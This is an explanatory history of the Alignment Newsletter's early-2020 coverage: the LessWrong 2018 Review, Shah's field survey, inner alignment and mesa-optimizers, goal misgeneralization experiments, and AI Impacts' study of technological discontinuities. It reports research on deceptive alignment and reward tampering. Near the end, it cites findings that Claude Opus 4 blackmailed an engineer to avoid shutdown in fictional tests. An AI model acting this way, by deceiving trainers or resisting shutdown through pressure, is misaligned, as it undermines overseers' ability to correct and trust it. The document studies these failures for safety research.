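# The Alignment Newsletter, January to March 2020: Reviews, Inner Alignment and Discontinuous Progress

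## The newsletter and two reviews of the field

The Alignment Newsletter was a weekly email digest of research on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, founded it in April 2018. It grew out of emails he had been writing for colleagues at the center, and the first numbered issue went to Shah and one test recipient. After a year it had 889 subscribers. The *Alignment Newsletter* wiki page on the EA Forum, a site for the effective altruism movement, listed over 2,400 in April 2021 and over 2,600 by May 2022. The readership in early 2020 was therefore somewhere between the 2019 and 2021 figures. Regular publication ended in 2022.

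Shah wrote most of the newsletter. According to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019), eight people were writing summaries by September 2019, all with the option of being paid, and Georg Arndt had taken over as publisher. Each item began with a summary, labelled with the summarizer's name, which was meant to make the case as the original authors would. A signed opinion followed, and sometimes a second. In a 2019 issue, Shah agreed with his co-writer Flo about some work on reward tampering (an AI interfering with the signal that scores it) but disagreed with one of the researchers' examples, a puzzle based on the game *Baba Is You* in which moving the word "Reward" changes what earns points. The researchers called that move tampering, but Shah thought it was a legitimate way to play. Every summary also went into a public spreadsheet, which Shah regarded as the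 main product, with the weekly email as a by-product.

The thirteen issues from January to March 2020 led with these subjects:

| Issue | Date (2020) | Lead subject |
|---|---|---|
| AN #80 | 2 January | Four AI Impacts interviews with researchers optimistic about AI safety |
| AN #81 | 8 January | Universality: overseers that know whatever the AI they oversee knows |
| AN #82 | 15 January | How OpenAI distributed the training of its Dota 2 system |
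| AN #83 | 22 January | ReMixMatch, a way to train image classifiers with few labels |
| AN #84 | 29 January | Shah's survey of alignment work in 2018-19 |
| AN #85 | 5 February | Normative questions in alignment, and a new chatbot |
| AN #86 | 12 February | Experiments with people on debate and factored cognition |
| AN #87 | 19 February | What might happen as deep learning scales further |
| AN #88 | 27 February | The economics of principals and agents, applied to AI risk |
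| AN #89 | 4 March | A common formalism for learning preferences |
| AN #90 | 11 March | Self-reinforcing feedback loops in search processes |
| AN #91 | 18 March | Measuring an AI system's impact on its surroundings |
| AN #92 | 25 March | Contrastive predictive coding, a way to learn representations |

The newsletter's writers assumed readers knew some terms. Training a neural network means adjusting its many internal numbers to lower its loss, a score of how badly it does the training task (for a language model, how badly it predicts text). The usual method, gradient descent, calculates which small change to all those numbers would lower the loss fastest, makes that change, and repeats the process a very large number of times. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Takeoff is the transition from roughly that level to far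 more capable systems, and people in the field disagreed about whether it would happen in steps or in one jump.

### The 2018 Review: nominations and reviews

In the same weeks, many of the newsletter's readers were looking back at older work. LessWrong, a discussion site for rationality and AI, shares posts with the Alignment Forum, a narrower site for alignment researchers. LessWrong members wrote more than 2,000 posts in 2018, and in November 2019 the site's staff asked them which ones had held up. Shah took part in this exercise as an author, nominator and reviewer, though no issue of the newsletter led with it that quarter.

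*The LessWrong 2018 Review* (2019) lists three goals: better long-term feedback and rewards for authors, a "Best of 2018" collection online and in print, and common knowledge of what the community believed about its disputed posts. The staff set these goals because they thought upvotes and comments favored whatever was exciting or controversial that week, while a careful post that left little to argue with could go unnoticed. Waiting a year or more would let people ask whether they had kept using an idea. The staff offered authors $2,000 for the top three to five posts, and reviewers up to $2,000 for the best reviews.

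Nominations were open for less than two weeks, until 1 December. Only users with at least 1,000 karma, the site's reputation points, could nominate posts. Seventy-five posts received the two nominations needed to reach the review phase, in which anyone could assess what a post had added, whether its claims were sound, and how it might improve. The staff had planned to close this phase at the end of December but extended it into January because people travel over the holidays. In total, 39 users wrote 120 reviews. Several authors reviewed their own posts, sometimes critically, and some rewrote them.

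The reviews of one short essay are a fair example of what this produced. *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018) proposed that an AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. The definition depends only on motive, so an AI that buys apples because it believes its operator likes them is aligned, even if the operator prefers oranges. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, wanted a narrow definition to separate what he saw as the urgent problem from others, such as working out what people's values are, that he thought less urgent and likely to need different techniques. One nominator chose the essay chiefly for a comment by Shah, who had pointed out that Christiano was dividing the problem in a new way. The older division was to define the behavior we want and then find a way to get it, whereas Christiano's was to get the motivation right and then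 make the system competent enough to act on it.

Vanessa Kosoy, whose reviews were among the most upvoted, thought this distinction was drawn in the wrong place, because a well-meaning system's mistake can be an elaborate and catastrophic plan. Suppose an AI, Alpha, takes seriously the hypothesis that it lives in a simulation run by a hostile superintelligence, Beta, and Beta has designed the simulation so that the user in it would approve some irreversible act. Alpha goes ahead in good faith, and the real user suffers the consequences. By Christiano's definition, Alpha is still aligned. Kosoy also doubted that the definition could settle ordinary cases, such as whether a system is still trying to do what people want if it infers their goals from their behavior, starts from false assumptions about how they behave, and ends up with an entirely wrong goal. She preferred to look for a subjective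 regret bound. This involves choosing a learning procedure, writing down formal assumptions about the world, and proving that under those assumptions the system cannot do much worse than the best it could have done.

Shah replied that if Alpha can predict that the user would refuse, then it is hard to call Alpha well-intentioned when it goes ahead anyway. He also thought that Kosoy's own scheme depended entirely on its assumptions about the system's starting beliefs. Kosoy answered that the proof is there to show whether those assumptions are enough. Shah then offered an analogy in which you have to say whether 21 hidden coin flips came up mostly heads. You can build machine A, which is easy to make but misreports each flip 1 percent of the time, or attempt machine B, which is perfect but has only an even chance of being ready. Machine A gets the majority right about 97 times in 100, while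 betting on B, and guessing if it isn't ready, gets it right 75 times. But Shah chose these numbers, and Kosoy's worry was that nobody knew machine A's error rate. They did not settle the disagreement, but a voter who read the exchange could see that it was about whether a vague target that covers most of the danger is a better bet than a precise one that may arrive too late.

### The 2018 Review: the vote

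Voting closed on 19 January 2020. The staff had first planned to have voters rate each post from 1 to 10, but replaced this with a form of quadratic voting, in which expressing a stronger opinion takes disproportionately more points. Each voter had 500 points. The first vote on a post used 1 point, the second used 2 more, the third 3 more, and so on, so *n* votes on one post used *n*(*n* + 1)/2 points in total. Votes against a post used as many points as votes for it. Voters who did not want to calculate points could sort the posts into five bins, from "No" to "Crucial", and let the site convert the bins into votes.

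A voter with one clear favorite might give it 20 votes, which takes 210 of her 500 points. Giving her second choice 15 votes takes 120, and giving two more posts 10 votes each takes 55 apiece. The remaining 60 points are enough for 4 votes on each of six other posts, at 10 points per post. One more vote for the favorite would take another 21 points, so she would have to remove all her votes from two of the six minor posts and one vote from a third. She could cast only 31 votes if she put everything on one post, but 200 if she spread her points evenly over fifty. One real voter came close to the first extreme, using 465 points to cast 30 votes against a single post, "Realism about Rationality".

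Only 59 of the 430 eligible users voted, about one in seven, according to *2018 Review: Voting Results!* (2020). First place went to "Embedded Agents" by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, which describes what changes when an agent is part of the world it acts on. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "The Rocket Alignment Problem" came second. Christiano's "Arguments about fast takeoff", which argued for a gradual takeoff, came fourth, and Shah's "Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior" came twelfth. Twenty of the 75 posts were about AI, including six of the top sixteen, counting a tie for fifteenth place.

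The LessWrong staff also counted the votes of Alignment Forum users separately. The most noticeable change was that "Are minimal circuits daemon-free?" rose into the overall top ten. In it, Christiano asks whether even the smallest program for a task might contain a "daemon", a hidden process with aims of its own. Alignment Forum users, who are closest to the research, evidently rated the post higher than the general membership did, although with 59 voters in total, a few votes may account for the change.

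The organizers trusted the ranking only to within about ten places. A typical post had 17 voters, and two or three people casting moderately strong votes could change its score by 10 to 15, enough to move it some ten places. The organizers also made two mistakes. For the first half of the voting period, the site listed posts by number of nominations, fewest first, and the posts at the top of the page got perhaps 15 to 30 percent more voters than the rest. A software error also gave people a free extra vote against every post they opposed. The staff corrected for this error and found that few posts moved more than a place. They also threw out one ballot because the voter had spent 10,000 points, twenty times the budget.

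A commenter found a subtler flaw. Only the differences between posts affect a ranking, so a voter can save points by lowering every vote equally until they average about zero. The commenter illustrated this with a simplified rule in which *n* votes use *n* squared points. Giving five posts 10 votes each and 45 others none uses 500 points. Giving the five 9 votes each and the others minus 1 uses only 450 and leaves the same gaps. Hardly anyone did this. About 71 percent of all votes were neutral, and among the rest, votes in favor outnumbered votes against by nearly five to one.

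The more serious worry, raised in the comments under *2018 Review: Voting Results!* by someone involved in designing the system, was that voting had felt more like ranking posts by prestige than by truth or usefulness. The commenter cited "Affordance Widths", a post whose author was deeply unpopular on the site. It finished on minus 140, and the commenter, who thought its basic claim was true, doubted that readers who did not know the author would have scored it anywhere near so low. That post had nothing to do with AI, but the worry extends to the alignment posts, most of whose authors the voters knew by name. The correlation between a post's karma from the original upvotes and its result was only 0.36 (0.43 without "Affordance Widths"). This is slightly reassuring, because people were at least not simply repeating their first reactions, but it doesn't show whether they were voting for reputations.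 The commenter suggested asking voters separately next time whether they had thought about a post in the past year, whether they trusted its reasoning, and whether it should go in a public book.

The staff opened pre-orders for the book in December 2020. One skeptic had argued that with so few voters there could hardly be a thousand buyers, but another commenter later reported, with some surprise, that it had sold 1,000 copies. The staff had not committed to doing any of this again, and one of them wrote that it was "not obvious" it had been worthwhile. They did, however, open reviews of the posts of 2019, 2021 and 2022, in December 2020, 2022 and 2023 respectively.

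### Shah's survey of 2018-19

Four days after the vote count, Shah published a different kind of review, *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* (2020), at the suggestion of Ben Pace, one of the LessWrong staff who ran the 2018 Review. Shah selected from around 500 articles, mostly from 2019, and linked to over 300 of them. The long version was about 8,300 words, and subscribers received a summary of about 1,600 words as AN #84. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organizations in the field, drew attention to the review in its *February 2020 Newsletter* (2020).

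Shah did not rank the work or name authors or organizations in the text. He told readers this was a chance to decide which arguments mattered based on the ideas rather than on trust in whoever wrote them. This partly answers the complaint about prestige, but only for readers, since Shah knew whose work he was choosing. He also followed the newsletter's rule of writing each summary so that the original authors would accept it and putting his own opinions in italics.

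His review barely covered interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a trained model), uncertainty estimation, adversarial examples or assured autonomy, because he had not kept up with them. Decision theory got little more than a list of links. He also left out or only briefly linked papers whose main result was a better score on some measure, because he thought he could say little about them in a yearly review except that the score had improved. The review therefore covers the conceptual debate well but is little help in judging how well any technique worked.

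Shah described a field that agreed on very little beyond a modest starting point. Most accepted that superhuman agents need not treat people well, just as people need not treat gorillas well, and that we ought to have a good technical reason to expect that they will, but don't. Shah objected to an older, more ambitious argument. It held that a powerful AI must act as if it were maximizing a utility function, a numerical score over outcomes, because otherwise others could trick it out of its resources, and that such a maximizer would be dangerous. He argued that any behavior maximizes some utility function, so the mathematics alone does not show that an AI will pursue goals. He still found the informal reasons for expecting goal-directed AI quite strong. A rival picture, Comprehensive AI Services, replaced the single agent with many specialized systems. Critics replied that one integrated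 system would eventually outperform the specialized ones.

Much of the technical work began from the difficulty of telling an AI what people want. People's values have to be inferred from their behavior, which also reflects their beliefs and mistakes. A machine that learns from a human can do better than the human only if it can tell which parts of the behavior were mistakes. Some researchers proposed keeping the AI uncertain about human preferences, so that it has a reason to keep asking. This works only if the true preferences are among the possibilities the AI considers and its model of human behavior is right, and Shah noted that both are hard to ensure. Others pursued the more modest goal of corrigibility. A corrigible AI doesn't deceive its operators, asks when it is unsure, and lets them switch it off. Critics argued that machine learning would pick up the wrong idea of corrigibility.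 Shah was more hopeful. He answered that the plan was to train a second system to look for those failures, so that training could remove them.

The overseer needs to be at least as capable as the system it checks, and two proposals aim to make that possible. In iterated amplification, a person uses copies of an AI to answer the parts of a hard question. Training then produces a faster AI that imitates the whole team, and the process repeats. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge, in the hope that exposing a lie is easier than telling one. Both depend on what Shah called the factored cognition hypothesis, that a large enough tree of people, each with limited time, could solve any problem we care about. Many people doubted this because some thinking seems to require one person to keep a large context in mind, or to have an insight that can't be broken into parts. Shah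 left the question open and expected experiments to provide some evidence within the year.

The survey also covers simpler safeguards, including quantilization, which takes a trusted policy and picks at random from the best fraction of its actions. Picking from the top fifth, for example, can raise the chance of disaster by at most a factor of five. If the trusted policy fails at most 1 percent of the time, the upper limit is 5 percent after one round, 25 percent after two, and 125 percent after three, at which point it guarantees nothing. Designers can therefore use the method once, but they cannot keep repeating it to reach superhuman ability.

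The survey and the vote give different impressions of what was central to the field. Five of the nine posts that the organizers listed as the leading ones on AI were by Demski, Garrabrant or Yudkowsky, all of them at MIRI. The survey covers embedded agency in a couple of paragraphs, but it has several pages on value learning, robustness and the oversight of superhuman systems. The difference is partly because the voters were judging posts from 2018, while Shah wrote mostly about 2019. It must also be partly because Shah's own research was on learning from people.

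Takeoff was prominent in both reviews. Under Shah's concrete test, takeoff is continuous if the economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even that would be very fast, because a doubling now takes a few decades. Two posts had argued for continuous takeoff, mainly because nobody is likely to leap far ahead when many people are already working to improve something. Shah had seen no compelling reply, but noted that many researchers still disagreed. He thought the question mattered chiefly because the answer determines whether people will have time to notice and fix problems as they come up.

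## Inner alignment: how training can produce the wrong goal

Much of the work in Shah's survey was about finding the right objective for an AI system. Even with the right objective, training might produce a system that pursues a different one, because training selects only for good scores and more than one goal can produce them. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) named this the inner alignment problem. Between January and March 2020, the newsletter covered several attempts to broaden or add to the paper's account.

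### Models that search

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the person who designed it did all the searching. Most image classifiers aren't optimizers either. But a neural network could learn to run a planning algorithm that predicts the results of several plans and picks the best.

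There would then be two optimizers. The base optimizer is the training process, usually gradient descent, and it scores models by the base objective, which the programmers write. The trained network is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"), and it scores its own plans by a mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is whatever objective training happened to find that produced good results, and nobody writes it. Outer alignment means matching the base objective to what the programmers want, and inner alignment means matching the mesa-objective to the base objective.

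The paper illustrates the problem with an agent that learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door. Every door in training happens to be red. An agent that looks for doors and an agent that looks for red things get identical scores, so the scores don't steer gradient descent toward the first. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, the first agent goes to a door, while the second navigates just as skillfully to something red.

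In *2-D Robustness*, Mikulik (2019) distinguished this from the more familiar failure in which an agent becomes confused in unfamiliar surroundings. He thought competence with the wrong goal was generally more dangerous, since a capable enough system might also be good at stopping people from shutting it down, so for some systems we might prefer total confusion. Hubinger and colleagues were most worried by an extreme case they called deceptive alignment, in which a model's behavior in training would look fine because it understands the base objective and does well on it, but only as a means to some other end.

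But why would training produce a model that searches at all? Hubinger and colleagues offered a toy calculation. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Suppose training can supply *P* bits, and the environment contains *N* kinds of situation that each need a completely different policy. Whatever training spends on tuning the model's habits has to be divided among all *N*. If the model itself can do *x* bits of search when it runs, it can apply all of them to the situation it is in. Building such a model takes *f*(*x*) bits of training, so the total for each situation is

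(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

and the model assumes that training settles on the *x* that makes this largest. To see the effect, take the invented values *P* = 10,000 and *f*(*x*) = *x*². The best *x* is then *N*/2. With 10 kinds of situation, the best model does 5 bits of search, which raises the total only from 1,000 bits to 1,002.5. With 100 kinds it does 50 bits, and the total rises from 100 to 125. With 200 kinds, all the training goes into building the search, and the total doubles from 50 to 100. The more varied the environment, the more search helps.

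Their other main argument was about compression. Training tends to favor simple models, and a method for solving mazes takes less space to describe than a list of every turn in one very long maze.

Hubinger and colleagues presented all this as theory and said that the systems of 2019 contained no dangerous mesa-optimizers. They also saw reasons why training might not produce mesa-optimizers. Gradient descent can reach a model that searches only through a series of small improvements, and a partial search algorithm may be useless. A penalty on running time would favor ready-made heuristics over search. They also conjectured that the smallest circuit for a task could never be a mesa-optimizer, which was the question in "Are minimal circuits daemon-free?", the post that Alignment Forum voters had voted into the top ten.

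A later post, *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, extended the point about running time. With a fixed computing budget, search uses time and memory that could go into running a better policy, and gradient descent doesn't favor short descriptions strongly enough to make up for this. That seems a serious problem for the compression argument, but it applies only to explicit search. The author allowed that training might still select for other kinds of goal-directed behavior.

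### Does inner alignment depend on human values?

Inner alignment looks like a problem that has nothing to do with what people value. If we knew how to train an AI to pursue any objective we gave it, an alien civilization could use the same method with quite different objectives. Matthew Barnett argued against this in "Inner alignment requires making assumptions about human values", which Shah summarized in AN #85 of the Alignment Newsletter. His argument goes roughly like this:

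1. An inner-aligned agent has to behave acceptably in situations that differ from its training.
2. In training, the agent gets information about the objective only from the training cases, and many different objectives fit those cases equally well.
3. The agent therefore has to generalize, by extending some objective to cases it has never met.
4. Which extension counts as correct, and which mistakes count as catastrophic, depends on what people prefer.
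5. So nobody can fully solve inner alignment without making some assumptions about human values.

The maze agent gives a simple test, since its two candidate objectives agree on everything in training:

| What the agent reaches | Present in training? | Reward for "reach a door" | Reward for "reach something red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A red door | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| A bare wall | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| A blue door | No | 1 | 0 |
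| A red object that isn't a door | No | 0 | 1 |

The agent can't learn what to do about the last two rows from the first two, however much it practices on them. We think "door" is the obvious answer because we know what doors are for. Barnett considered letting the agent choose the simplest objective that fits, but simplicity depends on the language used to describe the objective, and "red" may well be simpler than "door".

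One commenter questioned the second step. Suppose the designer of a moon lander wants to protect an astronaut in a blue spacesuit, and writes a rule that subtracts 10 points whenever there is a blue pixel below the craft. If nothing blue appears in training, the rule never affects the training scores. But a lander that predicted what its camera would show after each possible action, and ran the designer's code on the prediction, would still follow the rule. This design avoids Barnett's conclusion because all the human judgment is in the outer objective. It also requires accurate predictions and an objective written as code, and most of what people care about is hard to write that way.

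Shah agreed that the agent needs some extra information, but suggested that corrigibility could supply it. A corrigible maze agent that found the doors were no longer red could stop and ask which it should look for. It would have to recognize that the color of the doors was worth asking about and the color of the floor was not. That takes some idea of what people care about, though far less than a full account of their values. Shah thought that whether this counts as depending on human "values" depends on what one means by the word. Barnett's conclusion therefore seems right in the weak form that training scores are not enough by themselves. Corrigibility doesn't escape the problem entirely, because an agent that learned to ask questions in training also has to generalize that habit correctly.

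### Wrong goals without search

In December 2019, Barnett had already questioned the focus on search. He asked why mesa-optimizers should be the main real-world danger if even humans don't fit the definition, since presumably no part of the brain stores an explicit objective that the rest tries to maximize. *Malign generalization without internal search* (Barnett, 2020), which appeared in AN #83 on 22 January, followed up with an example.

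His example is another lander. A pair of flags marks each landing pad, but in training the pads are also always red. The agent learns a short list of rules. If red ground is to the left, it runs the left thruster at 45 percent and the right at 50 percent. If red ground is to the right, it does the reverse, and if red ground is directly below, it runs both at 35 percent. It never compares plans or scores outcomes. Yet if the pads are blue and a nearby crater is red, it will steer competently into the crater. Its behavior fits two descriptions equally well: it is mistaken about where the pad is, or it wants to reach red ground. More knowledge of the world wouldn't correct it, because it was right about where the red ground was.

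Barnett thought very capable agents could have the same structure, with an outer list of rules that calls powerful subroutines, some of which might search. Evan Hubinger replied that this was just optimization with an objective that changes from case to case. He also thought, tentatively, that a system would need real optimization to be capable enough to pose a serious risk. Barnett answered that you can invent an objective for anything, and that saying a calculator maximizes the probability of displaying whatever it displays doesn't explain how it works.

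The disagreement matters in practice because researchers who inspect a model for the objective that its search uses may find nothing in a system like Barnett's lander. Hubinger was concerned about a system whose objective and search keep changing each other. He wasn't worried about a fixed list of rules, which he thought would be easy to read. In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah generally agreed that powerful agents could follow heuristics, and noted that people with different intuitions were unconvinced. A MIRI researcher also doubted that removing internal search would eliminate the problem, but suggested that the remaining cases might need a name other than inner alignment.

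### Demons

Hubinger and Barnett were concerned with what training selects for. Wentworth (2020), in *Demons in Imperfect Search*, described how the search process itself might go wrong. He imagined a ball rolling down a hilly surface with many dimensions. The ball responds only to the slope where it is, plus some random jostling, so a small bump can keep it from a steep drop just to one side. Some bumps run alongside its path and steer it. Where two bumps push in different directions, the ball follows one and leaves the other behind, so over a long descent it tends to end up beside the bumps that steer most strongly. Eventually high walls confine it to a winding path on which it hardly descends. Wentworth called such self-reinforcing patterns demons.

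Wentworth's best real example is from chemistry. A chemical system moves toward states of lower free energy (roughly, energy available to do work) through small random changes. Reactions often have to get over an energy barrier first, even when the final state has lower free energy. Early in the Earth's history, some chemicals happened to raise or lower these barriers in ways that led to more copies of themselves. Those copies changed the barriers further, which produced still more copies and eventually led to life. Living things now conserve free energy that the original process would have run down. Wentworth also gave the example of managers who make themselves look good by changing how their company evaluates its staff, which makes it easier to keep looking good without making any profit.

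Several readers thought Wentworth had only redescribed local minima, the low points where a search gets stuck because every small step leads uphill. He replied that the important part was the competition, in which bumps that steer the ball well keep their influence at the expense of others. There is no such competition when a ball just falls into the first pit it meets. He thought the competition could happen only in landscapes where a bump that steers the ball now is likely to keep steering it later, and he didn't know how to state that condition mathematically. Another commenter objected that a feedback loop is not an optimizer, and that any account of demons should show them deliberately choosing to reinforce themselves. Wentworth had left open whether demons are intelligent. In his account, the second optimizer is the selection process that produces them, as evolution produced cells.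 This answers the objection only where there are several patterns to select from.

A user called DaemonicSigil tried to produce a demon on purpose in "Tessellating Hills". The post ran gradient descent, with some random noise, on this loss function:

*L*(**x**) = −*x*₀ + *ε* · Σⱼ *x*ⱼ · splotchⱼ(**x**), with *j* running from 1 to *n*

The first term rewards the search for increasing *x*₀, which stands for the intended objective. Each of the 16 "splotches" is a repeating pattern of hills made from five random waves, and each is multiplied by its own *x*ⱼ. Suppose the ridges of splotch 7 happen to deflect the search toward higher *x*₇. Splotch 7 then grows in proportion to *x*₇ and deflects the search more strongly, which increases *x*₇ again. The constant *ε* was only 0.0025, so the patterns were weak at first, but by the time *x*₇ has reached 20π, or about 63, splotch 7 has a weight of about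 0.16.

The published run lasted 5,000 steps. For about the first 2,500, *x*₀ rose steadily while the other coordinates wandered. Between about steps 2,500 and 4,000, one combination of splotches reinforced itself and grew dramatically. After that, the search was stuck in a valley and *x*₀ stopped making progress.

DaemonicSigil agreed that the model was contrived and that it gave little idea of how common demons are. Because the feedback is built into the formula, the run shows only that plain gradient descent can fall into such a loop, not that the loss of a real neural network has the right shape for one. It also isn't clear that the run shows competition, since a reader got the same behavior with one splotch instead of 16, and a single splotch has nothing to compete with. DaemonicSigil pointed out that some random starting settings produced no demon, but another reader suspected that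 the search gets caught on the first ridge that slants across its path. If so, the readers who saw only local minima were at least partly right about this experiment.

Asya Bergal, who summarized both posts for AN #90, distinguished demons from mesa-optimizers. Training might produce a mesa-optimizer because searching is the best way to do well in varied environments. A demon comes from a self-reinforcing flaw in the training process and may not be an optimizer at all. Hubinger and colleagues had suggested that keeping AI systems to narrow tasks might make mesa-optimizers less likely, but on Bergal's account, demons could still appear on a narrow task where search has no advantage. But as a commenter on Wentworth's post noted, a computer program, unlike a chemical system, can restart or return to a saved checkpoint. This helps if someone notices that training has gone wrong.

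### What experiments found

Researchers soon produced the red-door problem in practice. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents by reward in simple video games. In CoinRun, the agent earned its reward by reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. In a maze, agents trained with cheese in the top right corner went to that corner wherever the cheese was. In another game, which Barnett had suggested in 2019, agents earned rewards for opening chests with keys. They trained where keys were scarce. When keys became plentiful, they collected them all before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys earned nothing.

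Langosco and colleagues defined goal misgeneralization by behavior. An agent misgeneralizes if it earns little reward in the new environment and its actions are, on average, more probable for an agent pursuing a goal than for a policy without one. The definition doesn't require the network to perform search internally, so it covers Barnett's lander as well as Hubinger's mesa-optimizers.

Adding variety to the training helped. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced the problem, but agents in the maze kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large region. Both remedies also fit Barnett's argument, since the researchers had to know which distinction mattered before they could choose training levels that revealed it.

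The closest match to the red doors was a maze whose goal was a yellow line. When the researchers replaced it with a yellow gem and a red line, the agent chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, apparently following color rather than shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) found that this explanation was too simple. The original game shrank its images before the agent received them, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a smaller maze without this flaw and trained over 1,000 agents.

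Most agents still chose the yellow gem over a red line, but many chose a green line over the yellow gem. The agent receives an image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both the red and green channels. Some agents had apparently learned to find the goal through the red channel and others through the green. Their training runs differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the levels it trains on. In a further batch of 512 agents trained to find a white line, exactly one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

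This makes the problem worse than the table's two columns suggest. People had thought of two possible goals, color and shape, but many agents had learned something else. A developer who tests one agent thoroughly may also learn little about the next one, even if the training procedure is the same. These were tiny mazes with pure colors, so the red and green channels probably matter much less in larger systems, but the dependence on chance may matter just as much.

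By 2026 researchers were studying similar questions in large language models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) started from an earlier finding that models from several companies sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in its own summary of the same name that Claude Opus 4 had done so up to 96 percent of the time. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had a perfect score on this test.

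Experiments by Kutasov and colleagues on older models bear on how goals generalize. In one training set, a user, not the model, faced a dilemma and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the model learned to give good advice. This cut the model's own misbehavior on the test to about zero. Training on cases that closely resembled the test raised scores on that test but did not improve results on separate audits. According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, 3 million tokens (fragments of words) of advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of imitation test cases. Training on example answers that included ethical deliberation lowered the blackmail rate from 22 to 3 percent, while the same answers without the deliberation lowered it only to 15 percent.

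A plausible explanation is that good behavior in a few similar scenarios fits many goals, just as reaching red doors does, and that reasons rule some of them out. This would support Barnett, since the reasons contain information about human values that the examples alone don't. Anthropic also reported in its summary that other behaviors kept improving on its automated alignment assessment, which suggests the newer models had learned more than how to pass the blackmail test.

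## AI Impacts' search for sudden jumps in technology

Shah cared about takeoff mainly because a gradual one would leave time to fix problems, such as a model that had learned the wrong goal. After a jump, the first system with a serious problem might already be too capable to control. He thought the risk was much higher for a discontinuous takeoff than for a continuous one.

AI Impacts, a small research group that studies how AI is likely to develop, had further reasons to care about sudden jumps. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* notes that a jump would make it easier for one party to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, and more likely that a single decision to deploy a system would matter enormously. To get a base rate, the group looked at how often other technologies had made such jumps.

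The project began in 2015, and AI Impacts' *Historical Continuity of Progress* dates several of its case studies to 7 February 2020. AN #90 summarized a collection of them on 11 March, before the work was finished. The summarizer had the impression that jumps happen, but rarely, and looked forward to the conclusions. Katja Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) presented them on 13 April, after the quarter had ended.

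### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how the researchers measured the size of a jump. They chose a metric with some historical data, such as the weight of cotton one worker could clean in a day. For each new record, they judged what curve the earlier records followed, usually a straight line or an exponential, and calculated the average rate of progress along it. They then worked out how many years of progress at that rate the new record represented, and subtracted the years since the previous record. For example, if the record is 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year, reaching 800 five years later represents 100 years of progress in five years, so the advance came 95 years early.

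AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) calls an advance a discontinuity if it came at least ten years ahead of the past trend. A moderate discontinuity is 10 to 100 years ahead, and a large one at least 100. A discontinuity is robust if a researcher judged that it lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. The robustness test was needed because some of the data were very thin. The figures for medieval book production, for example, are 50 or 100 years apart, so a point can easily be a century ahead of the best guess without being strong evidence of a sudden jump.

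Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. The metric is how many kilograms of TNT have the same explosive power as one kilogram of the explosive. In Grace's rounded figures, this rose from about 0.5 to 2 over about 1,000 years, and then to about 4,500 in 1945. If the old trend was exponential, explosive power doubled every 500 years. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes about 11.1 doublings, or roughly 5,600 years of progress. If the old trend was linear, it rose by 1.5 per 1,000 years, and the remaining increase of 4,498 would take about 3 million years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses an exponential with less rounded data and gets about 7,000 years.

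The jump is huge on any of these curves, but measuring jumps in years of progress can make small ones look large. When a trend doubles only every 500 years, an explosive just 1.4 percent stronger than the last record would be ten years ahead of the trend.

There was no clear jump in cost either. AI Impacts estimated that, in 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton around 1920, while an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of equivalent explosive power to build, or $111,000 including its share of development costs. The TNT figure leaves out the rest of the bomb, so conventional weapons probably cost more than this comparison suggests. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* compares costs per death instead, and finds that the wartime atomic bombs were about as expensive as firebombing but that by 1950 nuclear weapons were some ten times cheaper. That progress was fast, but it took a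 few years. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* considers one explanation for the lack of a clear jump, which is that people search hard for improvements in whatever they care about most and usually find plenty of small ones.

Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, pointed out that people who compared AI to nuclear weapons were often thinking instead of a single pile of nuclear material, which goes quickly from almost inert to extremely reactive as more is added. We can learn little from the history of explosives about whether one AI system could do something similar.

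### When the curve or a threshold makes the jump

Isambard Kingdom Brunel's iron steamship, the SS Great Eastern, was launched in 1858 and weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts had no long record of the world's largest ships, so it used the Royal Navy's biggest warships as a stand-in. *Historic trends in ship size* estimates that the Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of the trend, assuming that the size of those warships grew exponentially. The estimate depends heavily on the choice of curve.

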